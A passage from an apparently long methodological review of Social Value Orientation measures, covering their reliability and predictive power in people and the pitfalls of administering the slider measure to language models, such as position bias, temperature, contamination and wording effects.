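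A stronger argument for the labels is that people may fall into distinct types. Frei and colleagues found two spikes in the slider angles, near 10 and 35 degrees. These spikes are weaker evidence for types than they appear, because error-free linear agents would bunch at 7.82 and 37.09 degrees even if their weights on others' payoffs were spread evenly.

Fehr, Epper and Senn (2023) make the best case for types in *The Fundamental Properties, Stability and Predictive Power of Distributional Preferences*. They used a statistical method that weighs how well a set of types describes people's behaviour against the number of types. In each of four data sets, it produced three types: inequality-averse, altruistic and predominantly selfish. The types were very stable over time, and they predicted new behaviour as well as a model that let every person be different.

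This supports a small number of types, but not the usual ones. Their method separates people who want equality from people who want to help, while the prosocial label covers both. It found no competitive type, but Liu and colleagues point out that the participants were Swiss and that Switzerland has few competitive people, so a fourth type might appear elsewhere.

Researchers who want types can also base them on more information. Holzmeister and Kerschbamer describe nine types from Kerschbamer's equality equivalence test, defined by whether the weight a person puts on the other's payoff is positive, zero or negative when ahead, and separately when behind. Researchers can then identify people who are competitive only when behind.

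### What to report instead

A study that uses the slider should report the distribution of angles, preferably as a histogram, because an average of 22 degrees could describe a group of similar people or an even mix of individualists and prosocials. Publishing the answers to each item costs almost nothing and lets others check for equality-seeking in item 4 and for free harm in item 1. Beyond that, the right details depend on the claim:

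- If the claim is about why people are prosocial, report the index from the secondary items and how many people it covers.
- If it is about competition, report items 1 and 2 separately or add the triple dominance measure.
- If it is about the size of a weight, fit the weights when ahead and when behind, and give their standard errors.
- If it is about how people treat someone they know something about, measure SVO towards that kind of person as well as towards a stranger.

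A study can report types alongside these results when readers need them for comparison. It should then give the cut-points and the number of people who scored within a few degrees of one. It should also repeat the main analysis with the angle, since a result that appears only with the types may depend on where the cut-points are.

A full description of a single respondent still fits in a sentence. The person in the earlier scoring example scored 33.2 degrees when paired with an anonymous stranger, ranked the allocations in the order prosocial, individualistic, altruistic, competitive, and chose an allocation close to the equal split in item 4.

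## How stable and predictive the scores are in people

Researchers have tested whether people get about the same SVO score on another day and whether the score is related to their behavior outside the task. Their results set a standard for judging the same scores in artificial agents.

### The 2011 norming study

Murphy and colleagues recruited 56 people at a European university for three sessions, one week apart. Participants completed each measure twice: the triple dominance and ring measures in the first session, the slider and triple dominance measures in the second, and the ring and slider measures in the third.

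| | Slider | Ring | Triple dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who answered twice | 46 | 44 | 46 |
| Time between answers | 1 week | 2 weeks | 1 week |
| Correlation between the two angles | 0.915 | 0.599 | no angle |
| Same type both times | 89% | 68% | 70% |

On the slider measure, 98% of people gave consistent answers, compared with 55% on the ring measure. But people had more chances to make a mistake on the ring, which has 24items to the slider's six.

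The slider did best, but the study design favored it. Its two sessions were one week apart, while the ring's were two weeks apart. Participants had also answered 33 similar questions before the slider's first session, whereas they were new to the task when they first answered the other two instruments.

This probably affected the triple dominance measure most. The measure left 10 of the 46 people without a type in the first session but only two in the second. Of the 35 people who got a type both times, 31 (89%) got the same one, which matches the percentage on the slider.

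All these percentages overstate stability because most people fall into just two types. If the slider labels from the two sessions were unrelated, about 49% of people would still have got the same type twice.

The ring and slider angles correlated at between 0.54 and 0.72, depending on the sessions. Noise in both instruments limits this correlation. Given their retest correlations of 0.599 and 0.915, the two would correlate at only about √(0.599 × 0.915), or 0.74, even if they measured exactly the same thing. The ring and the slider therefore seem to measure largely the same thing.

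### Longer intervals and larger samples

Later studies of the slider have found lower correlations. In *Comparing the Slider Measure of Social Value Orientation with Its Main Alternatives*, Bakker and Dijkstra retested students after three months. De Matos Fernandes and colleagues followed 495 people from a representative Dutch panel through six monthly measurements. Frei and colleagues started with 1,009 American online workers and measured them six times over four years.

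De Matos Fernandes and colleagues also compiled earlier retests. Höglinger and Wehrli analysed the first two waves of the American panel, and Reyna and colleagues compared paid and hypothetical choices among Argentine students. Ackermann and Murphy's participants completed the slider twice, about an hour apart, and played a repeated game in between.

| Study | Time between answers | People | Correlation | Same type |
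|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ackermann and Murphy | 1 hour | 124 | 0.72 | |
| Murphy and colleagues | 1 week | 46 | 0.92 | 89% |
| Höglinger and Wehrli | 1 week | 872 | 0.79 | 86% |
| Reyna and colleagues, hypothetical | 1 week | 155 | 0.75 | |
| Reyna and colleagues, paid | 1 week | 62 | 0.35 | |
| de Matos Fernandes and colleagues | 1 month | 299 to 343 | 0.75 to 0.84 | 83% to 91% |
| Bakker and Dijkstra | 3 months | 86 to 89 | 0.60 or 0.70 | 78% |
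| de Matos Fernandes and colleagues | 5 months | up to 308 | 0.66 | |
| Frei and colleagues | 2 years | 451 | 0.64 | |
| Frei and colleagues | 4 years | 397 | 0.58 | |

The three-month row has two correlations because later papers report the result differently. De Matos Fernandes and colleagues, who include Bakker and Dijkstra, report 0.60 for 86 people, while Frei and colleagues report 0.698 for 89. Both figures are well below 0.915. The slider was still the most stable measure over those three months, when 71% of people kept their type on the ring and 67% on the triple dominance measure.

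Careless answers slightly inflate the "same type" column. Bakker and Dijkstra found that the slider labels the vast majority of random answers as prosocial or individualistic, so someone who answers at random in both sessions gets the same type about half the time. On the triple dominance measure, this happens less than 1% of the time.

The correlation of 0.35 for paid choices in Argentina is hard to explain. Payment alone is unlikely to be the cause, because choices were also paid in Murphy and colleagues' study and in the American panel, where the correlations were 0.915 and 0.79. With only 62 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.11 to 0.55.

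### Why one week is too short

A retest after one week can make preferences look more lasting than they are. People may remember their answers, especially since there are only six items and many people choose an option at one end of the line. Few people's circumstances change much in a week, and a mood or a money worry can last that long and shift both scores in the same direction, as a lasting preference would.

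With a sample of only 46 people, the plausible range around 0.915 runs from about 0.85 to 0.95. Höglinger and Wehrli found 0.79 after the same interval, which is below that range, so the difference between the two studies is probably not due to chance alone.

The American panel helps separate noise from real change because it repeated the slider after one week, two years and four years. Noise lowers all three correlations about equally, while real change mostly lowers the later two. If the one-week correlation of 0.79 is below 1 only because of noise, dividing the two-year correlation of 0.64 by 0.79 gives a correlation of about 0.81 between people's underlying preferences two years apart. The same calculation gives about 0.73 over four years. On that assumption, noise and real change lowered the two-year correlation by about the same amount.

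Angles in the panel had a standard deviation of 14 degrees and a one-week retest correlation of 0.79, so the standard error of a single score is 14 × √(1 − 0.79), or about 6.4 degrees. With a retest correlation of 0.915, it would be 4.1 degrees. By the usual formula for averaging repeated measurements, averaging about three sessions per person would raise the correlation from 0.79 to 0.92.

Many people repeat their answers almost exactly from month to month, while a few change them a lot. Among the 230 people who gave usable answers in all six Dutch waves, the average change from one month to the next was 4.0 degrees, but 45% of the changes were smaller than 1 degree and about 8% were larger than 13.6. (The paper reports an average of 3.4 degrees and puts 55% of changes below 1 degree, apparently because its calculation includes everyone's first month as a change of zero.)

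De Matos Fernandes and colleagues report an intraclass correlation of 0.78 for these 230 people, so about 78% of the variation in scores was between people and the rest was within the same person over time. This figure depends on which answers the researchers exclude. Raising the minimum vector length from 35 to 40 increases it to 0.90 but leaves only 103 people. A high retest figure may therefore apply only to the most consistent respondents.

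The correlation between neighbouring months also rose from 0.75 at the start to 0.84 at the end, possibly because practice made people more consistent or because less careful participants dropped out. Of these figures, 0.75 is the best for judging a study that measures people once, because people in such a study are also new to the task.

Group averages are much steadier than individual scores. In the American panel, the average angle fell by about 0.6 degrees a year, and women scored about 2.6 degrees higher than men. Older people's scores changed less than younger people's. An average can stay the same while individual scores change, because increases and decreases can cancel out.

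### Predicting cooperation

To test whether the slider predicts behaviour, Murphy and colleagues had another 100 people complete it and then play a single anonymous prisoner's dilemma. A lottery again decided which choices the researchers paid out. People with higher angles cooperated more often. The correlation was 0.239, so the angle accounted for about 6% of the variation in who cooperated.

If half of all players cooperate, a correlation of 0.24 means that roughly 60% of people with above-average angles cooperate, compared with 40% of the others. Guessing each player's move from their angle would be right about six times in ten, compared with five in ten for a coin toss. The estimate is rough, since with 100 people the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.42.

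Part of the problem is that a single move is hard to predict. In the American panel, people's moves in two prisoner's dilemmas two years apart correlated at only 0.33. If a lasting trait were the only thing connecting the two moves, it could correlate with one of them at no more than √0.33, or about 0.57. Noise in the slider matters much less. The slider's one-week reliability is 0.79, so removing all the noise would raise its correlation with cooperation only from 0.24 to about 0.27.

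Balliet, Parks and Joireman (2009), in *Social Value Orientation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, combined 82 studies and found an average correlation of 0.30 between orientation and cooperation, which means that orientation accounts for about 9% of the variation in cooperation. The correlation was 0.23 when participants were paid and 0.39 when they weren't. Murphy and colleagues paid their participants, and their correlation of 0.239 is close to the average for paid studies.

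This difference is a reason to be careful with unpaid studies. When no money is involved, people who want to look generous can do so at no expense in both the SVO task and the game. That would raise the correlation without showing what they would do for real money. But paid and unpaid studies may also differ in other ways.

SVO predicted cooperation no better in one-shot games than in repeated ones, although Balliet and colleagues had expected it to. It predicted slightly better in games where people give to a common pot (0.29) than in games where they take from one (0.22).

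Pletzer, Balliet and colleagues (2018), in *Social Value Orientation, Expectations, and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, found a similar average of 0.317 across 39 studies with 5,521 people. They drew partly on the studies in the earlier review, so this isn't independent confirmation.

Most of their studies used older instruments. In the six that used the slider, with about 1,370 people in total, the correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.30. The average weighted by sample size is 0.20, which corresponds to 4% of the variation. This is surprisingly low for the instrument with the highest retest reliability. One possible reason is that the triple dominance measure leaves out people who answer inconsistently. Differences in the studies' games and countries may also have contributed.

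A correlation of 0.2 is therefore a more realistic expectation than 0.3 for a new study with the slider. The study would need about 190 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

### What people expect the other player to do

A player in a social dilemma also has to guess what the others will do, and this guess is more closely related to cooperation than SVO is. Pletzer and colleagues combined three correlations:

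| Correlation between | Studies | People | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVO and own cooperation | 39 | 5,521 | 0.317 |
| SVO and expected cooperation | 32 | 4,689 | 0.207 |
| Expected cooperation and own cooperation | 34 | 4,932 | 0.626 |

More prosocial people expect more cooperation from others, which may explain part of the link between SVO and cooperation. To estimate how much, Pletzer and colleagues fitted a model that predicts cooperation from both SVO and expectations. With every variable in standard deviations, the weight is 0.196 for SVO and about 0.585 for expectations. SVO predicts expectations with a weight of 0.207, so its indirect effect through expectations is 0.207 × 0.585, or 0.121. Adding the direct effect of 0.196 gives the full 0.317, so expectations account for about 38% of the link.

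The same three correlations imply that SVO alone accounts for about 10% of the variation in cooperation, expectations alone for 39%, and both together for 43%. SVO therefore adds only about 4 percentage points once a researcher knows what people expect.

These calculations assume that expectations influence cooperation, but the decision to cooperate could also influence expectations. Someone who has decided to cooperate may assume that others will do the same, or may say so to justify the decision. Pletzer and colleagues point to an earlier review of 104 studies, which found the same correlation whether researchers asked about expectations before or after people made their choice. That is evidence against people inventing a justification afterwards. But people asked beforehand may already know what they are going to do, so the order of the questions doesn't show whether the expectation or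 the decision came first.

Pruitt and Kimmel proposed in 1977 that people cooperate only if they both want mutual cooperation and expect it from the other player. If so, expectations should matter to prosocials but not to individualists and competitors, who would rather exploit a cooperator. In the ten studies that allowed a comparison, expectations and cooperation correlated at 0.68 among prosocials and 0.58 among individualists and competitors, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. People with individualistic or competitive scores also tend to cooperate more when they expect cooperation.

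A linear agent wouldn't behave this way in a standard public goods game. Each point it contributes has the same net cost to it and the same benefit to the others, whatever they do, so its expectations don't affect its choice. In the textbook prisoner's dilemma, linear agents whose choices depend on their expectations cooperate when they expect defection and defect when they expect cooperation. The strong positive correlation in people fits better with a weight that is higher when they are ahead than when they are behind, as in Bruhin and colleagues' strong altruists.

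Pletzer and colleagues left out 15 older studies that had measured SVO by asking people whether they wanted to cooperate or compete in the game itself. Including them raises the difference in expectations between prosocials and others from 0.41 to 0.64 standard deviations. A measure that closely resembles the behaviour it is meant to predict will correlate strongly with it, but that correlation is little evidence that preferences carry over from one task to another.

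### A trait or a response to the situation

De Matos Fernandes and colleagues conclude that SVO is a personality trait. Frei and colleagues more cautiously call what the slider measures a "behavioral tendency", which is narrower than a trait but more stable than a single act. MacCoun and Polcz emphasize the situation more.

The slider was more stable than two economic games but less stable than personality questionnaires. Over two years, the test-retest correlation was 0.64 for the slider, 0.45 for the dictator game, in which one person divides a sum with another, and 0.33 for the prisoner's dilemma. The slider's advantage was not due only to its having six items, because item 4 alone reached 0.57. Over four years, the slider's correlation was 0.58, compared with 0.68 for agreeableness in a German study and 0.81 for a general measure of dark personality traits.

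Frei and colleagues also suggest that whether someone considers the other person at all is stable, while how much they do so depends more on the situation. They cite answers to item 4, which runs from altruistic to competitive and correlated at 0.55 over four years, compared with 0.24 for item 3 (altruistic to prosocial) and 0.31 for item 2 (competitive to individualistic). A simpler explanation is that nearly everyone in the Dutch panel chose the same end of items 2 and 3. When people barely differ on an item, small slips can lower its correlation a lot, even if their preferences haven't changed.

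Retests can't settle the dispute because they keep the situation the same. A person who reacts strongly to circumstances can still get the same score every time the task involves an anonymous stranger. In Ackermann and colleagues' experiment, the same people scored much lower when the other person was competitive than when the other person was prosocial.

Greiff and colleagues instead changed the format of the task, using shortened slider items. Scores from the different formats correlated as follows:

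| Formats compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Appointed decider and coin toss | 0.52 |
| Coin toss and both choices counting, shown as pairs | 0.53 |
| Both choices counting, shown as pairs and as a full table | 0.41 |
| Appointed decider and both choices counting, shown as a full table | 0.26 |

Greiff and colleagues argue that noise could hardly explain such low correlations, even if the retest correlation were 0.79. The first row gives a more direct comparison, because the same people answer the same short items and only one person's choice takes effect in either format. If those two formats correlate at 0.52, noise may explain much of the drop from 0.79. The further drop to 0.26 when people face a full table of joint results is better evidence that the format changes choices.

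They also found that people with prosocial scores in the pairs format became less generous with the full table, with their average falling from 32.8 to 27.4 degrees, while everyone else's average rose from 8.0 to 13.7. When two sets of scores correlate weakly, people who are extreme on the first tend to be closer to average on the second. A correlation of 0.41 would by itself predict averages of about 26.5 and 14.2 degrees, so the shift can be explained without their suggestion that people move towards what they expect an average player to do.

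To find out how much of a score reflects the person, researchers would have to test the same people with several formats and repeat each format later. They could then check whether a person's scores differ more between formats than between repeats of the same format.

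## Giving the instruments to a language model

Testing the same people in several formats is expensive, and they remember their earlier answers. A language model normally starts each conversation with no record of earlier ones, so a researcher can cheaply give it the slider hundreds of times, in dozens of versions. The published instructions leave open many details that hardly matter for people, but some of these details can change a model's score from individualistic to prosocial.

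### Who gets the points

In the slider measure, the respondent divides points between "you" and "the other". A language model could be choosing for itself, for a character described in the prompt or for a user whose money it manages, and the weight it puts on the other's payoff may differ between these cases.

*Social Priors* (2026) offers some evidence. The researchers asked a model which of two tasks benefiting different parties it would rather do, and used a form of the logit rule to fit a utility to each beneficiary. Helping the user had a utility 1.57 higher than helping a third party and 2.82 higher than benefiting the model itself. By the logit formula, the model would choose the user's task over the third party's 83% of the time, and over a task benefiting itself 94% of the time. If points work like tasks, this model would look altruistic when dividing them between itself and the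 user, and much more selfish when dividing them between the user and a stranger.

The prompt should name both parties and specify whether the other party is a person. For an assistant that will negotiate or shop for someone, the natural "self" is the user, because the assistant's decisions will affect the user's payoff.

The researcher must also decide whether to ask the model for its own choice or for a prediction of a participant's choice. Marco Saponara and colleagues did both in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*. In the "blinded" prompt, they tell the model it is a participant in a behavioural experiment and ask which choice it most prefers. In the "unblinded" prompt, they tell it it is an expert in predicting human decisions and ask what a participant would prefer. They included the unblinded prompt because a model given little information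 about an experiment has to infer the context, and may infer different contexts in different conditions.

A model's prediction of how people will divide points is the right data to collect when the model stands in for human respondents. It is weak evidence of how the model itself will divide points, because a model that always keeps everything could still predict correctly that most people share.

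### Collecting the answers

Each item should go in a new conversation. If all six are in the same one, the model has its earlier answers in its context and may give consistent answers only because it is copying its own pattern, which makes the transitivity check a much weaker test. Abels and colleagues start a new conversation for every choice in their battery, but keep the rows of a price list together.

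A researcher can estimate how likely a language model is to choose each option by sampling its answer many times or by reading the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers. The model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the options are numbered 1 to 9, the probabilities of those nine digits show how likely each option is, without repeated sampling.

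When the model writes its answers, a setting called temperature controls how often it departs from its most likely token. Suppose it gives one option a probability of 60% and another 40%. At a temperature of 1, it picks them in those proportions. At 0.6, which Abels and colleagues used, it picks the first about 66% of the time, and at 0.1 about 98% of the time. Ten answers at 0.1 are therefore close to one answer copied ten times, and a researcher shouldn't treat them as ten participants. If a model answers directly and its choices follow the logit rule, changing the temperature changes the sensitivity λ but not the weight w.

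Saponara and colleagues turned option probabilities into a distribution of angles in four steps:

1. Divide each option's probability by the total for all nine options, so that they sum to 1.
2. List every possible set of six answers. There are 9⁶, or 531,441.
3. Multiply the six probabilities in each set to get the probability of the whole set, and compute its angle in the usual way.
4. Round the angles to whole degrees and add up the probabilities of all the sets that give the same angle.

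For example, suppose a model is certain to choose (85, 85), (100, 50), (85, 85) and (85, 15) in items 1 to 4. In item 5 it chooses (100, 50) with probability 0.6 and (75, 75) with probability 0.4. In item 6 it chooses (100, 50) with probability 0.7 and (85, 85) with probability 0.3.

| Item 5 | Item 6 | Probability | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 50 | 100, 50 | 0.42 | 7.8° |
| 75, 75 | 100, 50 | 0.28 | 14.6° |
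| 100, 50 | 85, 85 | 0.18 | 16.3° |
| 75, 75 | 85, 85 | 0.12 | 23.8° |

The model's most likely answers to the items give an angle of 7.8 degrees, but the average of the distribution of angles is 13.2 degrees, and 12% of the distribution is in the prosocial range.

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the answers are independent, which is reasonable when each item has its own conversation. But the result describes one model's uncertainty, not the variation in a population. People who give generously in one item tend to do so in the others, while a model that is undecided in every item has no such pattern. Saponara and colleagues also had access to only the five most likely tokens, so their calculation gave at least four of the nine options in each item a probability of zero.

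Token probabilities can also indicate a different answer from the one the model then writes. *My Answer is C* (2024) found this with survey questions, and *Look at the Text* (2024) found that written answers were generally more accurate on a test of knowledge. Both tested models that are now old, but checking a sample of written answers against the probabilities takes only a few minutes.

The probabilities of the answer digits are less useful when a model reasons before it answers. The reasoning has usually determined the digit by then, so the uncertainty lies in which reasoning the model writes, and the researcher has to sample complete answers. Saponara and colleagues turned reasoning off, which limited them to models that allow this, while Abels and colleagues left it on at low effort.

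Reasoning can change a model's answers. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) had models divide sums of $5 to $15 with another person, with and without a cue meant to induce sadness. Models that reasoned first gave more after the sad cue, as the researchers expected of people, while the others responded less consistently. A score measured with reasoning off is therefore a poor guide to an agent that will run with reasoning on.

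### Why the order of the options must vary

In the published order, the first options of the six slider items are (85, 85), (85, 15), (50, 100), (50, 100), (100, 50) and (100, 50). Suppose a model pays no attention to the payoffs and always picks the first. It collects 470 points for itself and 400 for the other, an average of 78.3 and 66.7, and its angle is

arctan((66.7 − 50) / (78.3 − 50)) = arctan(16.7 / 28.3) = 30.5°.

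| Answers | Mean for self − 50 | Mean for other − 50 | Angle | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the first option | 28.3 | 16.7 | 30.5° | prosocial |
| Always the last option | 31.7 | 8.3 | 14.7° | individualistic |
| Random, on average | 30.0 | 12.5 | 22.6° | on the border |

Reversing the options swaps the first two rows. The same model would be classified as prosocial with one layout and individualistic with the other, although it has no preference about points.

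The transitivity and length checks detect a model that always picks the first option, but a partial bias is harder to detect. Suppose an individualist model gives the other person 85 points in item 1, and so should score 7.8 degrees, but picks the first option 30% of the time regardless of the payoffs. Its average payoffs give a score of 13.4 degrees in the published order and 9.5 in the reversed order. Pooling the two orders gives 11.4, which is still too high. Comparing the orders reveals the bias, but pooling them does not remove it. The bias pulls the score towards 30.5 degrees in the published order, 14.7 in the reversed order, and 22.6 when the two are pooled.

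Order can also matter when the model makes no mistakes. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found position bias concentrated in choices between options of nearly equal utility. If an individualist takes the first option in item 1 and a joint-gain maximiser does so in item 5, the items where they are indifferent, reversing the order moves the individualist from 7.8 to −7.8 degrees and the joint-gain maximiser from 37.1 to 52.9. (Rounding means that two of the nine options in item 5, (88, 63) and (63, 88), total 151 instead of 150. A model that adds up the totals exactly will pick one of these and score 41 or 49 degrees.)

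*Utility Engineering* (2025) argues that order effects are often a model's way of expressing indifference when it has to pick something. If so, averaging over both orders is the right treatment, and it gives 0 degrees for the individualist and 45 for the joint-gain maximiser. The individual items help to distinguish indifference from a response to position. If reversing the order changes only the answer to item 1 or item 5, indifference is a good explanation, but if it changes most answers, the model is probably responding to position.

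Models can favour an option for its position or its label, so a careful design moves the payoffs between positions and also changes the labels. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) gave models long lists of candidates and found that they still favoured the early ones when the numbering ran backwards, so renumbering the options isn't enough. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that models often favour a particular letter such as "B". Researchers who fit weights can add a term for position to the choice rule, as *Social Priors* does, and estimate the bias along with the preferences.

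*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* found position bias pronounced in models with fewer than 32 billion parameters and nearly absent in models that reason before answering. That finding is about task performance, so it may not apply to the slider, where no option is correct.

The older instruments handle position bias better. The triple dominance measure assigns no type to a model that always picks the same letter. On the ring measure, if every item lists its two points in the same direction around the circle, a model that always picks the first option selects each of the 24 points once, so the chosen payoffs sum to zero.

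### Two experiments with the slider

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to use the slider with language models in *Heterogeneous Value Alignment Evaluation for Large Language Models*. They used SVO conditioning to test how well a model could act on an assigned orientation. They asked each model to describe a person with, for example, altruistic values, then told it to pretend to be that person. In one version, they also had it state a goal for the task. The model then answered the six items in the same conversation, in the published order, and explained each choice. They tested eight models, including GPT-4 and Claude, ten times each at a temperature of 0.1.

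GPT-4 came closest to its assigned orientation in all four cases, and Claude was second. Most models did well when told to be prosocial and worse when told to be altruistic or competitive. The paper also reports that models followed prosocial and altruistic instructions better than individualistic and competitive ones, and suggests that safety training discourages selfish answers.

The scoring makes these patterns hard to interpret. Each model's mark was 60 minus the distance between its angle and a target, and the targets were 45 degrees for prosocial, 57.15 for altruistic, 0 for individualistic and −12.04 for competitive. A model that ignored its instructions altogether would get these marks:

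| Answers | Prosocial | Altruistic | Individualistic | Competitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the first option | 45.5 | 33.3 | 29.5 | 17.5 |
| Random, on average | 37.6 | 25.5 | 37.4 | 25.3 |

A model that always chose the first option would show the same advantage on prosocial and altruistic instructions, and one that answered at random would show the same weakness on altruistic and competitive ones. GPT-4 clearly followed its instructions, but position bias or confusion could explain much of what the paper attributes to safety training in the weaker models. The paper also sets the altruistic and competitive targets at the borders of those types, so a perfect altruist, at 61.39 degrees, scores lower than a model that barely qualifies as altruistic.

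In an October 2026 experiment, Saponara and colleagues measured models without assigning them an orientation. They gave the six items to four GPT models, two versions of Qwen 3.5, Llama 3.3 and Gemma 4. Each model answered under the blinded and unblinded prompts, with the nine options in standard and inverted order.

On average, models scored higher when predicting a participant's choice than when choosing as the participant. The difference was small for most models, but GPT-5.4's score changed from self-interested to prosocial when the options were in the standard order. Inverting the order lowered the average score. The drop was clearest for Gemma-4-31B and GPT-5.4-Nano, while GPT-5.4's score rose.

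A preference for early options would produce the average drop, because it would pull scores towards 30.5 degrees in the standard order and 14.7 degrees in the inverted one. GPT-5.4's shift would require the opposite bias or a different way of breaking ties. Saponara and colleagues conclude that the scores are closer to profiles created by the task than to stable, human-like preferences, and the size of GPT-5.4's change supports this conclusion. They also found no link between these scores and the models' default play in a sequential game.

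All the average scores fell within the range of the most common human scores, which were 8, 35 and 37 degrees. This is weak evidence of resemblance to people, because always choosing the first option, always choosing the last and answering at random also give averages in that range.

### Refusals and misreadings

Some models decline to choose or say that it depends. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) compared forced choices between values with a version that also allowed "equal preference" and "depends". When asked about values in the abstract, the 24 models gave a neutral answer between 48% and 100% of the time. A forced choice therefore often records a preference that the model would not have expressed if it could have answered neutrally.

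Scoring the slider requires answers to all six items, so a researcher has to force a choice in at least one run. A second run with a "no preference" option is also worth doing, because an individualist should choose that option in item 1 and a joint-gain maximiser should choose it in item 5. If a model chooses it on every item, the angle calculated from its forced choices means very little.

Abels and colleagues retry invalid or cut-off answers up to three times and then treat them as missing. This is sensible for formatting errors, but repeating a question until the model stops refusing changes the result. A model might refuse mainly when the selfish option looks harsh, and dropping those runs would leave a sample of its easier choices. The results should therefore report refusals for each item. Missing answers also cause fewer problems when fitting a weight than when calculating the angle,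 because each choice contributes separately to the likelihood.

A model can also answer confidently but reverse the payoffs. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a model acting as an altruist chooses (85, 50) in item 1, with the explanation that this gives 85 coins to the other participant and 50 to itself. The choice actually gives the other participant 50 coins, 35 fewer than the model could have given, with no benefit to itself. If a perfect altruist made only that mistake, its angle would fall from 61.4 to 57.0 degrees, just below the altruistic border.

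Asking for the chosen amounts as well as the option number helps to catch this, as it does on the paper version of the slider. Researchers can also put the other person's payoff first in half of the runs. Before the task, they can ask factual questions in separate conversations, such as which option gives the other person the most and which has the largest total. Saponara and colleagues tested eight models on the rules of the sequential game, and three passed less than 23% of the time. If a model fails a similar test on the slider, its score can't be interpreted.

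### Items that were in the training data

The slider's items and scoring formula have been public since 2011, so both may well be in a model's training data. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) tested 21 models on four widely used questionnaires. The models could recall items and how they are scored, and could adjust their answers to reach a target score. A researcher can easily adapt these tests to the slider by giving the model half of an item to complete, then asking for the scoring formula and for answers that would score 30 degrees.

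A model's knowledge of the test doesn't prove that this knowledge affects its answers. Altering the payoffs is a more direct check. For example, multiplying every payoff by 3 and adding 20 turns (100, 50) into (320, 170) and (85, 85) into (275, 275). A linear agent makes the same choices as before, as does an agent whose weight depends only on who is ahead. The centre moves from 50 to 170, so the angle is computed after subtracting 170 instead of 50.

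If the two versions give similar scores, the model is probably not relying on remembered answers. A difference is harder to interpret, because curved utility could also make a model respond differently to larger amounts. Using several altered sets, including one with amounts close to the originals, would help distinguish recall from curved utility.

A model might still recognise the pattern of the six lines and repeat memorised slider answers, so a stricter test uses new trade-offs. Suppose the model's answers to the published items give a fitted weight of 0.63. The model should then choose (80, 90) on a line from (100, 50) to (80, 90), where it gives up 0.5 points for each point the other gains, but stay at (100, 50) on a line from (100, 50) to (60, 100), where it would give up 0.8.

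### Wording and stakes

Most of the evidence on wording comes from the dictator game, with the model dividing the money. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) gave the game to eight models, most of them small, using ten neutral wordings with ten repeats each. They also varied the amount, the unit and the system prompt, the standing instruction a developer places before the conversation.

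The models typically chose an equal split, while people give away about 28% on average. Short system prompts such as "You are a helpful assistant" changed little. Long ones taken from commercial products changed more, and the one from DeepSeek made several models noticeably more generous. The DeepSeek and Claude models stayed close to an equal split under every condition. Small changes in wording affected Gemini's answers, and it gave away much more when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin". It also became more generous as the amount grew, whereas people usually become less generous.

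A single word describing the chooser can matter more than any of this. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B prompts that differed only in whether they called the decision-maker generous or selfish. The model gave away 49.1% with "generous", 22.1% with "selfish", and 46.4% when the prompt described no character.

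These percentages can't be converted into weights. Each dollar given costs the chooser one dollar, so a linear agent gives nothing if w is below 1 and everything if w is above 1. An equal split suggests a rule about fairness or a habit of giving the safe answer. The slider varies the cost of giving, so it could show whether the model trades one payoff against the other.

Outside the dictator game, wording can have a large effect. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) gave 82 models two logically equivalent descriptions of a vote that set individual against group interests. Option B received 4.3% of answers under one description and 68.8% under the other. This may be partly because the result of a vote depends on what others do, and the wording can suggest what they will choose. A slider item doesn't require guessing others' choices, so the effect of wording is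 probably smaller there, but it is still worth checking.

Testing several neutral wordings is more informative than repeating one wording more times. Repeats show only how much the model's answers vary with that exact text. More repeats can make the standard error tiny even though the score still depends on a phrase the researcher happened to choose.

### What a payoff means to a system that keeps no money

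A person who chooses (85, 85) over (100, 50) in a paid experiment gives up real money, but a language model making the same choice gives up nothing because it would not have been paid either way. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) includes a prompt saying that the tokens in a bargaining game "have real monetary value", but this changes only the text the model receives. Researchers therefore cannot really compare paid and hypothetical choices in language models as they do in people.

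The usual reply to a sceptic who might conclude that the weight is undefined is that a utility function summarises choices and makes no claim about what lies behind them. If a model gives when it loses less than about 0.6 points for each point the other gains, and keeps when it would lose more, across different items, orders and wordings, then a weight of 0.6 describes those choices and predicts similar ones. Leng and Yuan (2023) take this position in *Do LLM Agents Exhibit Social Behavior?* They found that most of the eight models they tested did not choose purely out of self-interest, but they use terms like "self-interest" as labels for statistical regularities. *Large language model psychometrics*, a review by Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), likewise treats a trait as a systematic pattern of responses.

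The reply works only to the extent that the model's choices are consistent. If they switch at 0.6 with one wording and at 0.2 with another, the weight describes the model together with its prompt, and researchers have to report both. The reply also doesn't justify saying that the model cares about the other person, or that it would make the same choice if its own payoff had consequences.

Researchers can attach consequences to the payoffs within the task. The points could be a budget that the agent needs for a later job, so giving some away makes the job harder. If the agent acts for a user, the points could be that user's real money.

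### A checklist

Before the test:

- Name who receives each payoff, and decide whether the model is choosing or predicting.
- Use the system prompt and reasoning setting that the agent will have in use.
- Check that the model can read the payoffs correctly.

During the test:

- Put each item in a new conversation.
- Run every item in at least two option orders, with several neutral wordings.
- Include at least one set of altered payoffs.
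- Ask for the chosen amounts as well as the option number.

In the results:

- Give the exact model version, date, temperature and full prompts.
- Show the angle for each order and wording separately before any average.
- Compare the angles with 30.5, 14.7 and 22.6 degrees, the scores of a model that ignores the payoffs.
- Count refusals and invalid answers for each item.
- Publish the individual answers or option probabilities, so that others can fit a weight.

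## Whether a language model's score predicts its conduct

A score that passes all these checks still describes only how a model chooses between payoff pairs. Researchers usually want to use it to support one of three larger claims:

- The model has a stable weight on others' payoffs, which it carries from one task to another.
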